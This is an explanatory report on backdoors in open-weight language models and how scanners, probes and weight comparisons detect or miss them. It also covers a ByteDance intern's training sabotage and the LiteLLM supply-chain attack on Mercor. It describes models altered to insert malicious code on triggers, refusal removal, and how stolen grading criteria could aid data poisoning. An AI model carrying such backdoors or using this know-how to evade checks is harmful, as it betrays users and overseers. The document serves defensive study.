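In other demonstrations, the victim triggers the backdoor by doing ordinary work. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models that its author altered to insert malicious code whenever they edited a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The models did this every time in his tests and behaved normally on the other tasks he tried. The trigger in Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* was a request to summarise the day's meetings. The Developpez article reports that David Kaplan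 of the company Origin built a model that emails data to an outsider when someone uses it for drug discovery. An attacker using this kind of trigger needs no access to the victim's prompts, which removes one practical obstacle to a backdoor attack. These accounts all come from people in the security business, and independent researchers have yet to repeat the tests.

### How a product inherits a backdoor

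If a downloaded model contains a backdoor, a company that builds on it takes in the backdoor well before it releases its own product. Many products are now built on downloaded models. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) lists several that use Chinese open-weight models, including the coding model of the software company Cursor, the legal model of Harvey and an in-house model at Thomson Reuters. None of them is known to contain a backdoor. Companies that download directly from the original developer have to trust fewer parties than those that use someone else's altered copy.

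According to ProjectDiscovery, people most often download altered weights to get an "abliterated" model, which can no longer refuse requests. To make one, someone finds the direction in the model's internal calculations that corresponds to refusing and subtracts it from the weights. The published weights are supposed to differ from the original, so a difference gives users no reason to be suspicious. Files that run malicious code when loaded are a separate danger, and ordinary malware scanners can look for them.

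The idea that a model can inherit a backdoor is older than today's language models. Researchers usually trace it to *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, although *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces hidden behaviour in a neural network to work by Geigel in 2013. Gu and colleagues trained a system to recognise American road signs, and to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever it had a particular sticker on it. They then retrained a backdoored network on Swedish signs, as a company adapting someone else's model might do. The sticker still lowered the new system's accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average.

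A company that downloads a model with a backdoor cannot assume that its own fine-tuning will remove it. Training on clean data weakened some of the backdoors in the pretraining experiments, but earlier research found that safety training does not reliably remove backdoors.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss it

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. An attacker then trains the model to agree with the user whenever the prompt begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:". Without that phrase, the model still gets about 88% of its answers right.

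Suppose the company tests this model on 10,000 prompts and the phrase never appears. A model with a perfect backdoor gets the same score as a clean one:

| Model | Correct answers without the trigger | Correct answers with the trigger and a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8,800 of 10,000 | about 8,800 of 10,000 |
| Backdoored | 8,800 of 10,000 | 0 of 10,000 |

A larger benchmark helps very little. If a trigger turns up by chance in one prompt in a million, the probability that 10,000 prompts contain none is

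(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

The company would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. It would then have to notice one suspicious error from a model that already gets 12% of its answers wrong.

Triggers that occur in ordinary work are easier to catch. A tester who asked AISLE's models to edit files from many well-known projects, including Linux, could trigger the backdoor. But the tester would have to check the resulting code for security flaws to notice it, since flawed code could still get full marks on a benchmark that only checks whether the code works.

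### Reconstructing the trigger

Since guessing the trigger is impractical, some detection methods try to work it out from the model. One approach, trigger inversion, starts with a possible harmful output and searches for a small addition to the input that produces it across many prompts. If a very short addition has this effect, the examiner investigates it as a possible trigger.

This approach was arguably the most successful in TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. Outside evaluators tested the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say that trigger inversion held up better than weight analysis as models grew, but needed much more computing. In their summary, they rank the two approaches without giving an overall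 detection rate, and they warn that methods developed for images often failed on text.

The search for a trigger is far larger in language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers, and a trigger can also be a subject or situation with no fixed wording. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

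Microsoft found a way to narrow the search. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits the tendency of models to memorise parts of their training data, and to reproduce the poisoned parts especially readily. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally structure a conversation. The model continues with text of its own, which often contains fragments of the poisoned examples.
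2. The scanner extracts short strings from this text as possible triggers.
3. It measures what each string does to the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention to itself almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output much more predictable, because the model is about to give the attacker's chosen response.
4. It ranks the strings by how closely they match this behaviour, and an examiner can test the ones at the top.

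The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger because backdoors in language models are usually "fuzzy", meaning that part of the trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often activates them too. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough.

Microsoft tested the method on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the harmful output was insecure code, which varies between requests, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The method is therefore less reliable against the kind of behaviour in the Semgrep demonstration.

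Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner with a true rate as high as about 20% could still raise no false alarms in a sample that small. Even a much lower rate would be a problem for a large repository. If a repository held a million models, 100 of them backdoored, a scanner that caught 88% of the backdoored models with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 88 backdoored models and about 10,000 clean ones. A company checking the single model it plans to use can investigate a false alarm, but the operator of a large repository would need a far more precise scanner.

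The first step may also fail when the trigger has no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter title, which would not have activated the backdoor. The test did not cover the full scanner, only the assumption it depends on, that poisoned material comes out in free generation.

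### Inspecting weights and internal activity

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model. An examiner typically collects a reference set of clean and backdoored models, calculates the same statistics for each, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then check a new model quickly. In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues found that this worked best on small models for which such a reference set existed. In large models, the traces were too faint to distinguish from normal variation.

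Examiners can also run the model and feed its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing a prompt, into a simple classifier called a probe. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes on deliberately backdoored research models detected when the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given a random triggered prompt and a random ordinary prompt, the probe would score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked without any training examples containing the trigger.

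However, a probe can detect a prompt containing the trigger only after someone has entered one. It can monitor a finished product, and perhaps stop it before it acts, but it would have found nothing wrong during the 10,000-prompt benchmark. It may also fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

An examiner may miss a backdoor by looking for the wrong signal inside the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. Probes trained to identify the language of a text still classified the triggered prompts as English through most of the model's later layers. An examiner who searched those layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor.

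In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied two models with similar backdoors that switch the output to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components. Some components separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but changing one of these did not necessarily change the output. Other components did control the behaviour, and removing them could suppress the language switch.

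A detector may also flag behaviour that nobody planted. TrojAI found that models often develop "natural Trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these as they would a planted trigger. Luria reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write an insecure app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one, and calls this a geopolitical trigger. Luria's company, Hirundo, publishes a modified version of the model without this difference. The difference would matter to a customer whatever its cause, but it could have arisen without anyone intending it, so it is not enough to show an attack.

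### Comparing a model with its original

If an altered model comes from a known original, an examiner can subtract the original's weights and study only what changed, which is much easier than searching the whole model. slabb reports in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* that ProjectDiscovery's fine-tuning used about 43 million adjustable parameters, equal to 0.6% of the original model's parameter count. The examiner can also give both models the same prompts and look for differences in their answers or activations.

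A difference in the weights shows that someone changed the model, but not why. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the examiner has to find any harmful change among the useful ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two models for testing methods that attempt this. One repeats a fixed hostile sentence when the trigger appears, while the other answers normally but adds a fact about whales. The whale model probably resembles a careful attack more closely, because its answers vary and remain useful.

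The comparison is also reliable only if the original is clean. If the first developer planted the backdoor, or someone else did so by poisoning the developer's data, the original and an honest copy will both contain it.

Semgrep argues that publishing a model's weights does very little to help buyers predict its behaviour. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, replies that open weights make independent audits possible, because comparison, trigger reconstruction and activation probes all require access to the model. The post adds that a malicious copy has a different cryptographic hash from the official release, so companies that accept only the official file avoid the copy.

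flyingpenguin is right that outsiders can examine an open-weight model in ways that a closed service does not allow. But neither a matching hash nor a digital signature on the file can reveal a backdoor that was already there when the developer published it. Both sides end up asking for records of how the model was made. flyingpenguin goes further and suggests checking a model by training it again from verified data, which would require the developer to publish the data and someone to pay for the training.

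### A backdoor that testing cannot find

Better testing cannot find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir (2022) proved that an attacker can give a model a backdoor that no efficient test can find from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

Their construction uses a digital signature, a cryptographic method with two keys. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker takes a normal model, h, and adds a component that checks whether each input contains a valid signature. The altered model, h′, behaves as follows:

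- h′(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature
- h′(x) = h(x), for every other input

The model contains the public key, and the attacker keeps the secret key. The attacker can activate the backdoor by making small changes to an input that encode a signature in it. An examiner would have to produce a valid signature to find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. An efficient way to find such an input would also be an efficient way to forge signatures, which contradicts the assumption that the signature method is secure. If forging a signature took 2¹²⁸ attempts, an examiner who tried a billion inputs a second would need about 10²² years.

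The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the examiner has limited computing power and cannot see the model's internals, and that the attacker supplies the finished model and can build the signature check into it. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, although someone could attach the same kind of check to a program that generates text.

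Someone who inspects the weights might notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second construction, for certain simple types of model, that hides the backdoor even from someone who can see all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly manipulates the random numbers it uses. The proof that this backdoor is hidden depends on a further assumption, that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve, and does not cover large language models trained in the usual way.

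Developers who control their own training are in a much better position, because an outsider can't add the signature check or manipulate the randomness if they run trusted code and generate the random numbers themselves. The theorem does not show that poisoned data alone could teach a model to check signatures. The backdoors Microsoft studied were much cruder and often responded to half a trigger.

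A defender may also be able to disrupt a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding random noise to inputs before a classifier processes them, which can destroy a hidden signature. With a language model, the defender might instead reword each prompt. This could remove a secret phrase but not a trigger such as working on the Linux kernel, since any useful rewording has to keep the subject.

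### Removing or containing a backdoor

A company that finds a backdoor may still be unable to repair the model. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem. The methods tested in TrojAI reduced the danger but could leave some of the vulnerability in place.

One reason is that a backdoor may be spread across the model. According to slabb, setting ProjectDiscovery's changes in the later layers to zero only reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 77%. If the company still has the clean original, it can discard the altered copy and repeat its own fine-tuning. If the backdoor was in the original, the company needs another model or a removal method, which may be incomplete. One such method trains the model to behave safely while researchers disturb its activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis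 of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved removal in the tested models even when the researchers did not know the trigger.

Running the agent in a sealed environment, without real credentials or a connection to unapproved addresses, would have stopped ProjectDiscovery's attack. These restrictions don't help when the code the model writes is itself harmful. To catch harmful code, the company has to review and scan the model's code as it would a stranger's contribution, even if the model passed every test.

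## The intern who sabotaged training at ByteDance

Someone who works for an AI developer can interfere with a model's training directly, without putting poisoned text on the web or publishing a doctored model. In the summer of 2024, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, interfered with the training of a model his colleagues were building. The case became public that October as a mixture of fact and rumour, and two years later the people involved still disagree about how much he did.

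### What ByteDance confirmed and what others added

ByteDance published a statement on 19 October 2024, after messages about the case spread on the Chinese social network WeChat. In the English version that Futurism quotes, the intern "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in the commercial technology team. The company said this had not affected its formal commercial projects, its online business or its large models. It had dismissed him in August and informed his university.

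Wu, a reporter at TechNode, relays more detail from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. Jiemian reported that the intern was frustrated with how the team allocated its resources and exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face to put destructive code into the team's shared models. The engineers who investigated the unstable training reportedly couldn't find the cause. ByteDance later gave the same motive. Xu (2024) reports in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training* that a company notice of 5 November said he had tampered with code in June and July. Jiemian's report remains the source for the claim about Hugging Face.

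The WeChat messages had also claimed that the sabotage hit more than 8,000 GPUs (the chips that do the calculations in training) and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called this seriously exaggerated. Lv notes in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* that the company did not disclose the real amount. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, nevertheless states a $10 million loss as fact.

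### Whether the losses could have been that large

A rough calculation helps here. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, which is an assumption, then

8,000 GPUs × $2 = $16,000 an hour

$10,000,000 ÷ $16,000 = 625 hours, or about 26 days

ByteDance would have lost $10 million only if all 8,000 GPUs had run for 26 days without producing anything useful. A $30 million loss would have taken 78 days, longer than June and July combined. Neither loss is very plausible, because engineers can usually return to a checkpoint saved before the trouble began. They lose much more if the damage is subtle and has already got into the checkpoints.

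ByteDance claimed 8 million yuan in damages, or about $1.1 million. At the same assumed price, that would pay for 8,000 GPUs for less than three days. The company may have claimed only what it thought it could prove, but it had no obvious reason to ask for a ninth of its losses. The calculation leaves out the time people spent looking for the fault, which may have been a large part of the real cost.

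### The lawsuit and two conflicting accounts

A court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted ByteDance's lawsuit on 25 November 2024. Besides the 8 million yuan, the company wanted a public apology and 20,000 yuan for expenses. An unnamed source inside the company told a Chinese newspaper that ByteDance sued because the intern kept denying any wrongdoing, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*.

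The court found that he had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000), but rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for an apology. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by the technology desk of a Chinese news site, describes this ruling and says ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, relaying an interview with Bloomberg, says he also lost all his wages. He says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his wages plus some of the legal costs, so the two penalties may be the same money.

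Tian Keyu told his side in a podcast on 12 October 2026, after he had founded a company and raised nearly $30 million. According to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), he said that another intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their programs, and that the team's leader had not stopped this. Tian said he had GPT write a program that froze or stopped that intern's jobs, and that he ran it by hand about five times in roughly ten days. He accepts that this was wrong but rejects the word "poisoning".

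Former colleagues answered the next day with a long document that three people signed with their real names. 凤凰网科技 checked the signatories' public profiles and found that two are joint first authors on Goku, a ByteDance video generator. This makes it likely that they were there, but it doesn't confirm their allegations. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) also stresses that the allegations come from one side only.

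| | ByteDance | The intern | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June to July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 |
| What he did | Tampered with code to disrupt training | Stopped or froze one intern's programs | Altered shared software; they also blame him for altered model weights |
| What it affected | One research project | One person's experiments | LlamaGen (an image generator), then Goku |
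| Why | Anger over resources | Anger at how another intern treated colleagues | More expensive projects became the main target |

In all three accounts, he deliberately interfered with training. ByteDance's dates fit neither of the other accounts, and a judgment for breach of contract doesn't settle which account is right. The colleagues say the first project, LlamaGen, used no more than 100 GPUs, so at $2 per GPU-hour, wasting all of that compute for four months would have cost at most about $580,000. They give no comparable figure for Goku.

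The case may not have involved a language model. Mo and Goh (2024) describe the target as the company's infrastructure for training large language models, but the projects the colleagues name generate images and video. Language, image and video models share the same weakness because developers train them with similar software on shared machines.

### Why sabotage looks like bad luck

A training run repeats the same few steps. Software called the data loader fetches a batch of examples, and another program divides them among the machines. Each machine calculates the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and a gradient, which shows how to adjust every weight to reduce the loss. The machines then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment.

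One bad machine can therefore affect the whole model. Suppose 99 machines supply a correct gradient, g, and one supplies a gradient 100 times too large. The average is

(99g + 100g) ÷ 100 = 1.99g

Every weight now moves about twice as far as it should on all 100 machines. An engineer who watches only the average gradient sees a somewhat unstable run, but checking each machine's gradient separately would immediately show which one was wrong.

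Crashes and sudden jumps in the loss also happen without sabotage. If a machine with eight GPUs breaks down once every three years on average, a cluster of 1,000 such machines has about one breakdown a day. Faulty settings, damaged data and programming mistakes cause more failures. According to 快科技, the colleagues' document describes Goku runs that stopped or whose loss suddenly jumped, while the same code worked at other times. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause. Even when a run recovered after a change, they couldn't be sure the change had fixed it.

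Sabotage that only makes results slightly worse is harder still to notice. Two honest runs of the same experiment give slightly different scores because they start from different random numbers. By a common statistical rule of thumb, an experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference needs about

n = 16 × (σ ÷ δ)²

runs of each kind, where σ is the usual spread between runs and δ is the difference. If sabotage lowers a score by as much as scores normally vary, the team needs 16 suspect runs and 16 clean ones. Few teams can afford that for a large model, and they may well decide that the research idea was bad and drop it.

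The colleagues say they found the tampering by accident. On 30 July 2024, while investigating another failed run, someone noticed strange changes to PyTorch's data loader in one machine's software environment. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had used it. The next day the team found code in the intern's personal directory that appeared to interfere with data distribution and gradient handling. According to the document, as reported by 快科技, the scripts used administrator rights to replace PyTorch's files and then restored the old modification dates and permissions. If so, checking the modification dates would not have revealed the changes.

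According to the document, he had also taken part in the team's meetings about the failures. If so, he could have followed the search for the cause and steered it away from himself. Someone outside the team should therefore check the access logs in an investigation of unexplained failures.

### Model files that run code

Jiemian's story about Hugging Face, as Wu relays it, fits a known class of weakness, although it doesn't identify the vulnerability. Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. The standard example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which PyTorch has long used for its model files. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding a saved object, and a step can call almost any function available to Python. If an attacker adds a harmful step, the victim's computer runs it while opening the file, with the victim's permissions.

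On a training cluster, this can spread widely. A colleague who loads a shared model from such a file may give whoever made the file control of the colleague's account, and of any code and data it can change. The model can still load and work normally, so the colleague has no reason to suspect anything. Recent versions of PyTorch reduce the danger by accepting only a limited set of objects by default, but users can switch this off, and some do to open older files.

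Safetensors, a file format that Hugging Face developed, contains no instructions. The file starts with the name, size and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The program that loads it only copies the numbers into memory. A developer who accepts only safetensors files blocks this route, apart from possible bugs in the loading program.

The safetensors format doesn't check the weights, so a file can hold a backdoored or secretly damaged model as easily as a clean one. It also doesn't cover the Python code that some models need to have supplied alongside the weights in order to run.

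Model-sharing sites scan uploads for dangerous files. A scanner can read the steps in a pickle file without running them and check the functions they call against a list of known dangerous ones. An attacker can try a dangerous function that isn't on the list, or pack the file so that the victim's software can read it but the scanner can't. Allowing only listed functions is safer but blocks some legitimate models. Converting the file to safetensors is better if the developer does it on an isolated machine, because converting it requires opening the original.

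Neither measure would have been enough at ByteDance if the former colleagues are right. They say LlamaGen's training kept failing until one of its authors downloaded a fresh copy of flan-t5-xxl, a Google language model that the project used, from Hugging Face. By their account, the public copy was clean, and the weights in the team's shared directory had been altered inside the company. Safetensors would have loaded the altered weights without an error, and it doesn't protect against changes to PyTorch itself. Comparing the shared file's cryptographic hash with the original's would have exposed the alteration in minutes.

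### Controls on people who can change training

An unnamed industry insider told Lv that the incident showed a lack of permission isolation, the practice of giving people access only to what their own work requires. The intern's account supports this. He says the other intern had administrator rights and used them to stop colleagues' programs, and that he himself could get into that intern's programs and stop them. On a better-run cluster, researchers could read the shared models but not change them, and could stop only their own jobs. Tighter permissions also help protect against insiders copying the weights or training a hidden aim into the model, which the same access may allow.

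Companies also need to revoke access when staff no longer need it. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes another Beijing company, which told its staff in the summer of 2024 that they would lose access to an old cluster. On 3 September an engineer logged in with his old password, which still worked, and used the highest administrator rights to delete another department's files. The command ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it, destroying 89 terabytes of data, including training material, and halting model training. The engineer said he had thought nobody needed the files, but prosecutors concluded that he wanted the space to run an outsider's model on the company's machines. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison.

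Code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it takes effect, doesn't catch sabotage by someone who replaces PyTorch's files directly on a machine. The remedy is to start every run from a fixed, approved copy of the software and to check each file's hash first, because a saboteur can restore an altered file's date but not its hash. The checking program and the list of correct hashes need to be stored where the researchers can't edit them.

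Logs should also be out of reach of the people whose actions they record. The login records at ByteDance narrowed the search to one person within a day, but only after someone had found the altered code by chance. A log shows which account was used, but the account's owner may not be the person who used it, so a log works best as a starting point for questions.

Reproducible runs could have let the team start the search earlier. If the team records the code, data order, random numbers, software and machines used for each run, it can repeat a short part of the run on a clean machine. If the same code fails on one machine and succeeds on another, that suggests a problem with the machine or its software. Repeated runs rarely match to the last digit, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The team therefore has to accept small differences between runs, and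 it could miss tampering whose effects are equally small.

Two-person approval is a stronger safeguard because no one person can alter a shared model or the software for a major training run. It fails if the two people collude or if the second approves without reviewing the change. An administrator who can bypass the approval system needs a similar check.

Researchers can reasonably object that all this slows them down. They change code many times a day, and much of their work is trying things that will probably fail. The insider who spoke to Lv accepts that real-time monitoring is expensive and hard to coordinate between departments. But hash checks and logging run automatically, and researchers can still change their own small experiments freely. Only changes to what other people depend on have to wait for a second person.

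The time needed for review depends on the team. If a group makes 20 such changes a week and each takes 15 minutes to review, that adds up to five hours a week, or 260 hours a year. If two engineers had spent half their time looking for the fault in Goku from May to July, they would have used about 520 hours. With these assumed numbers, review would save as much working time as it takes if it prevented one such episode every two years. Sabotage may well be rarer than that, but reviewers would also catch honest mistakes, which are surely far more common.

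## The LiteLLM compromise and the breach at Mercor

An outsider can get much the same access as an insider by tampering with software that a developer installs. In March 2026 criminals altered Trivy, a program that checks other software for security flaws, and used it to steal the credentials of LiteLLM, a project that many AI developers use. They then published malicious versions of LiteLLM. Mercor, a company that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, later confirmed that the attack had affected it.

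LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' language models in a single format. Each model provider identifies its customers by an API key, a secret string that works like a password. A company can run LiteLLM as a gateway, which adds the right key to each request and passes it on. The gateway then holds every provider's key in one place, often beside cloud credentials and database passwords. A thief who takes them can run models at the company's expense and may be able to read its stored data. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* puts downloads at more than 95 million a month. Many of those come from other AI tools that install LiteLLM automatically, so a company can be running it without having chosen it.

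### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Developers commonly run Trivy on a build server, a machine that automatically tests, packages and publishes their software. The attackers, a criminal group called TeamPCP, got into Trivy's project through an automated workflow on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) identifies a type of workflow that runs when a stranger proposes a change to the code. If a project configures it badly, the proposal can run commands with access to the project's secrets.

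On 19 March the group used one of Trivy's service accounts, which are for automated tasks, to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) adds that the group also took control of 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy on GitHub. A project that requested an older version by its label could therefore also receive the malicious code.

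LiteLLM's build server installed Trivy without specifying an exact version. According to the company's *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), every step of the build also ran in the same environment, and the credentials for publishing new releases were stored there permanently, where any program could read them. The malicious scanner could therefore take the token for PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages.

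The attackers used this token to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so anyone who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 also contained a startup file that ran the malware whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, server keys and database passwords, encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. ITPro reports that it also tried to spread through clusters of connected machines and could download more programs later.

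LiteLLM was one target in a longer campaign. Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign from Trivy to npm (the main index of JavaScript packages), the security company Checkmarx, LiteLLM and then, on 27 March, telnyx (a Python package for telephone services). At each step, the group could look for credentials that would give it access to the next project.

### How long the malicious versions were available

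LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the first upload at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The formal security advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, has the same date.

Accounts differ on how long the packages stayed up. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI stopped people from installing them. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives approximately three hours.

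PyPI's figure is the best of these, because its staff imposed the quarantine and published a timeline. The first user report reached them 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine after 40 minutes would have come before anyone had complained. The number of downloads also fits the longer period. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which gives

1,700 × 40 minutes = 68,000 installs

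1,700 × 152 minutes = 258,400 installs

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At the normal rate, the package could not be downloaded that many times in 40 minutes, but over 152 minutes the count is about 46% of all installs. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs fetched the newest version. There must be fewer victims than downloads, since one build server may download the same package many times a day.

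Security companies were still repeating the shorter figure in August. LiteLLM is more cautious in its advice than in its estimate, and tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check whether they are affected.

### What Mercor confirmed and what others claim

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists to help train AI models. Investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. According to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, Mercor confirmed a breach connected to LiteLLM, said it was "one of the thousands of companies" affected, and hired outside investigators. Its spokesperson did not comment on whether the intruders had reached customers' or contractors' data.

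Lapsus$, a group known for extortion, claimed responsibility and posted samples, which included internal Slack messages and material from Mercor's ticketing system. Two videos appeared to show Mercor's AI systems in conversation with contractors. If genuine, the samples show that someone gained extensive access to Mercor's internal systems, but they are little evidence of how much data was taken. The widely repeated figure of about four terabytes comes from the attackers, and extortionists have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

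The final step of the attack, from LiteLLM to Mercor's data, is the least documented. Mercor has tied its breach to LiteLLM, and the simplest explanation is that the malware stole a credential that gave access to Mercor's other systems. But the company hasn't publicly said how the intruders reached the data, and it isn't clear how Lapsus$ got it if TeamPCP ran the original attack.

WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta had indefinitely paused all its work with Mercor and that other large AI developers were reconsidering theirs. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause and an investigation to The Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), so the report about Meta is better supported than the reports about the other developers.

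By 23 April, contractors and others had filed at least seven class actions. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. The breach also drew attention to their complaints about Mercor's ordinary business, including its monitoring of contractors' computers and its alleged use of recorded interviews to train models. Mercor says it strongly disputes the claims, which it calls speculative.

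### What a data supplier's records reveal

A supplier that works for several competing developers holds information that each would want to keep from the others. A typical project includes a task design, which tells specialists what kind of problems to write, and criteria for grading the answers. The supplier also knows which customer ordered the work, how much of it, and by when.

Suppose a developer orders 2,000 medical cases about drug interactions. The grading criteria award three points for naming the interaction and two for recommending the right blood test, and deduct four for inventing a dose. A rival who reads this learns that the developer thinks its model is weak at prescribing, and roughly when it hopes to fix that. The rival also gets criteria that doctors may have spent weeks refining. These may be worth more than the finished answers, because the rival can use them to score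 its own model's attempts repeatedly during training.

The stolen records would also help someone who wants to poison the model, because they would show which project feeds which model, what an acceptable example looks like and what reviewers check. The attacker could then apply for work as a contractor and write answers that earn full marks but contain a planted phrase. Attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo worked with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, which would be 2.5% to 4.5% of the 2,000 medical cases. One or two busy contractors could supply that many.

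Contractors' personal details are also useful to attackers. An attacker could try to impersonate a contractor using their interview recording and identity documents, or use knowledge of who works on a project to decide whom to bribe. Leaked Mercor information also reportedly helped outsiders find Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

### Whether anyone altered the training data

The public accounts of the breach describe copied data, and none reports altered training data. The LiteLLM malware collected credentials, and Lapsus$ displayed stolen material.

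This is weaker than evidence that the data is intact. A stolen cloud credential often lets its holder change files as well as read them. An extortion group has to announce a theft to profit from it, but someone who had poisoned the data would keep quiet. Still, the groups involved seem to have wanted money, and planting a backdoor in a model that might be released a year later would be a slow way to get it. Alteration looks unlikely from what is known, but only Mercor and its customers can check.

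Investigators could check whether the intruders changed the data by comparing it with copies or cryptographic hashes stored elsewhere before 24 March. This wouldn't work for examples that contractors wrote while the intruders still had access, because no earlier version exists. For those, the investigators would need logs showing who changed each file.

### The stolen archive and a second compromise

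In August the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen through the malicious LiteLLM versions. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the archive contains 433,909 files. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 sets of build-server data in it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, said he had confirmed with several victims that the data was genuine.

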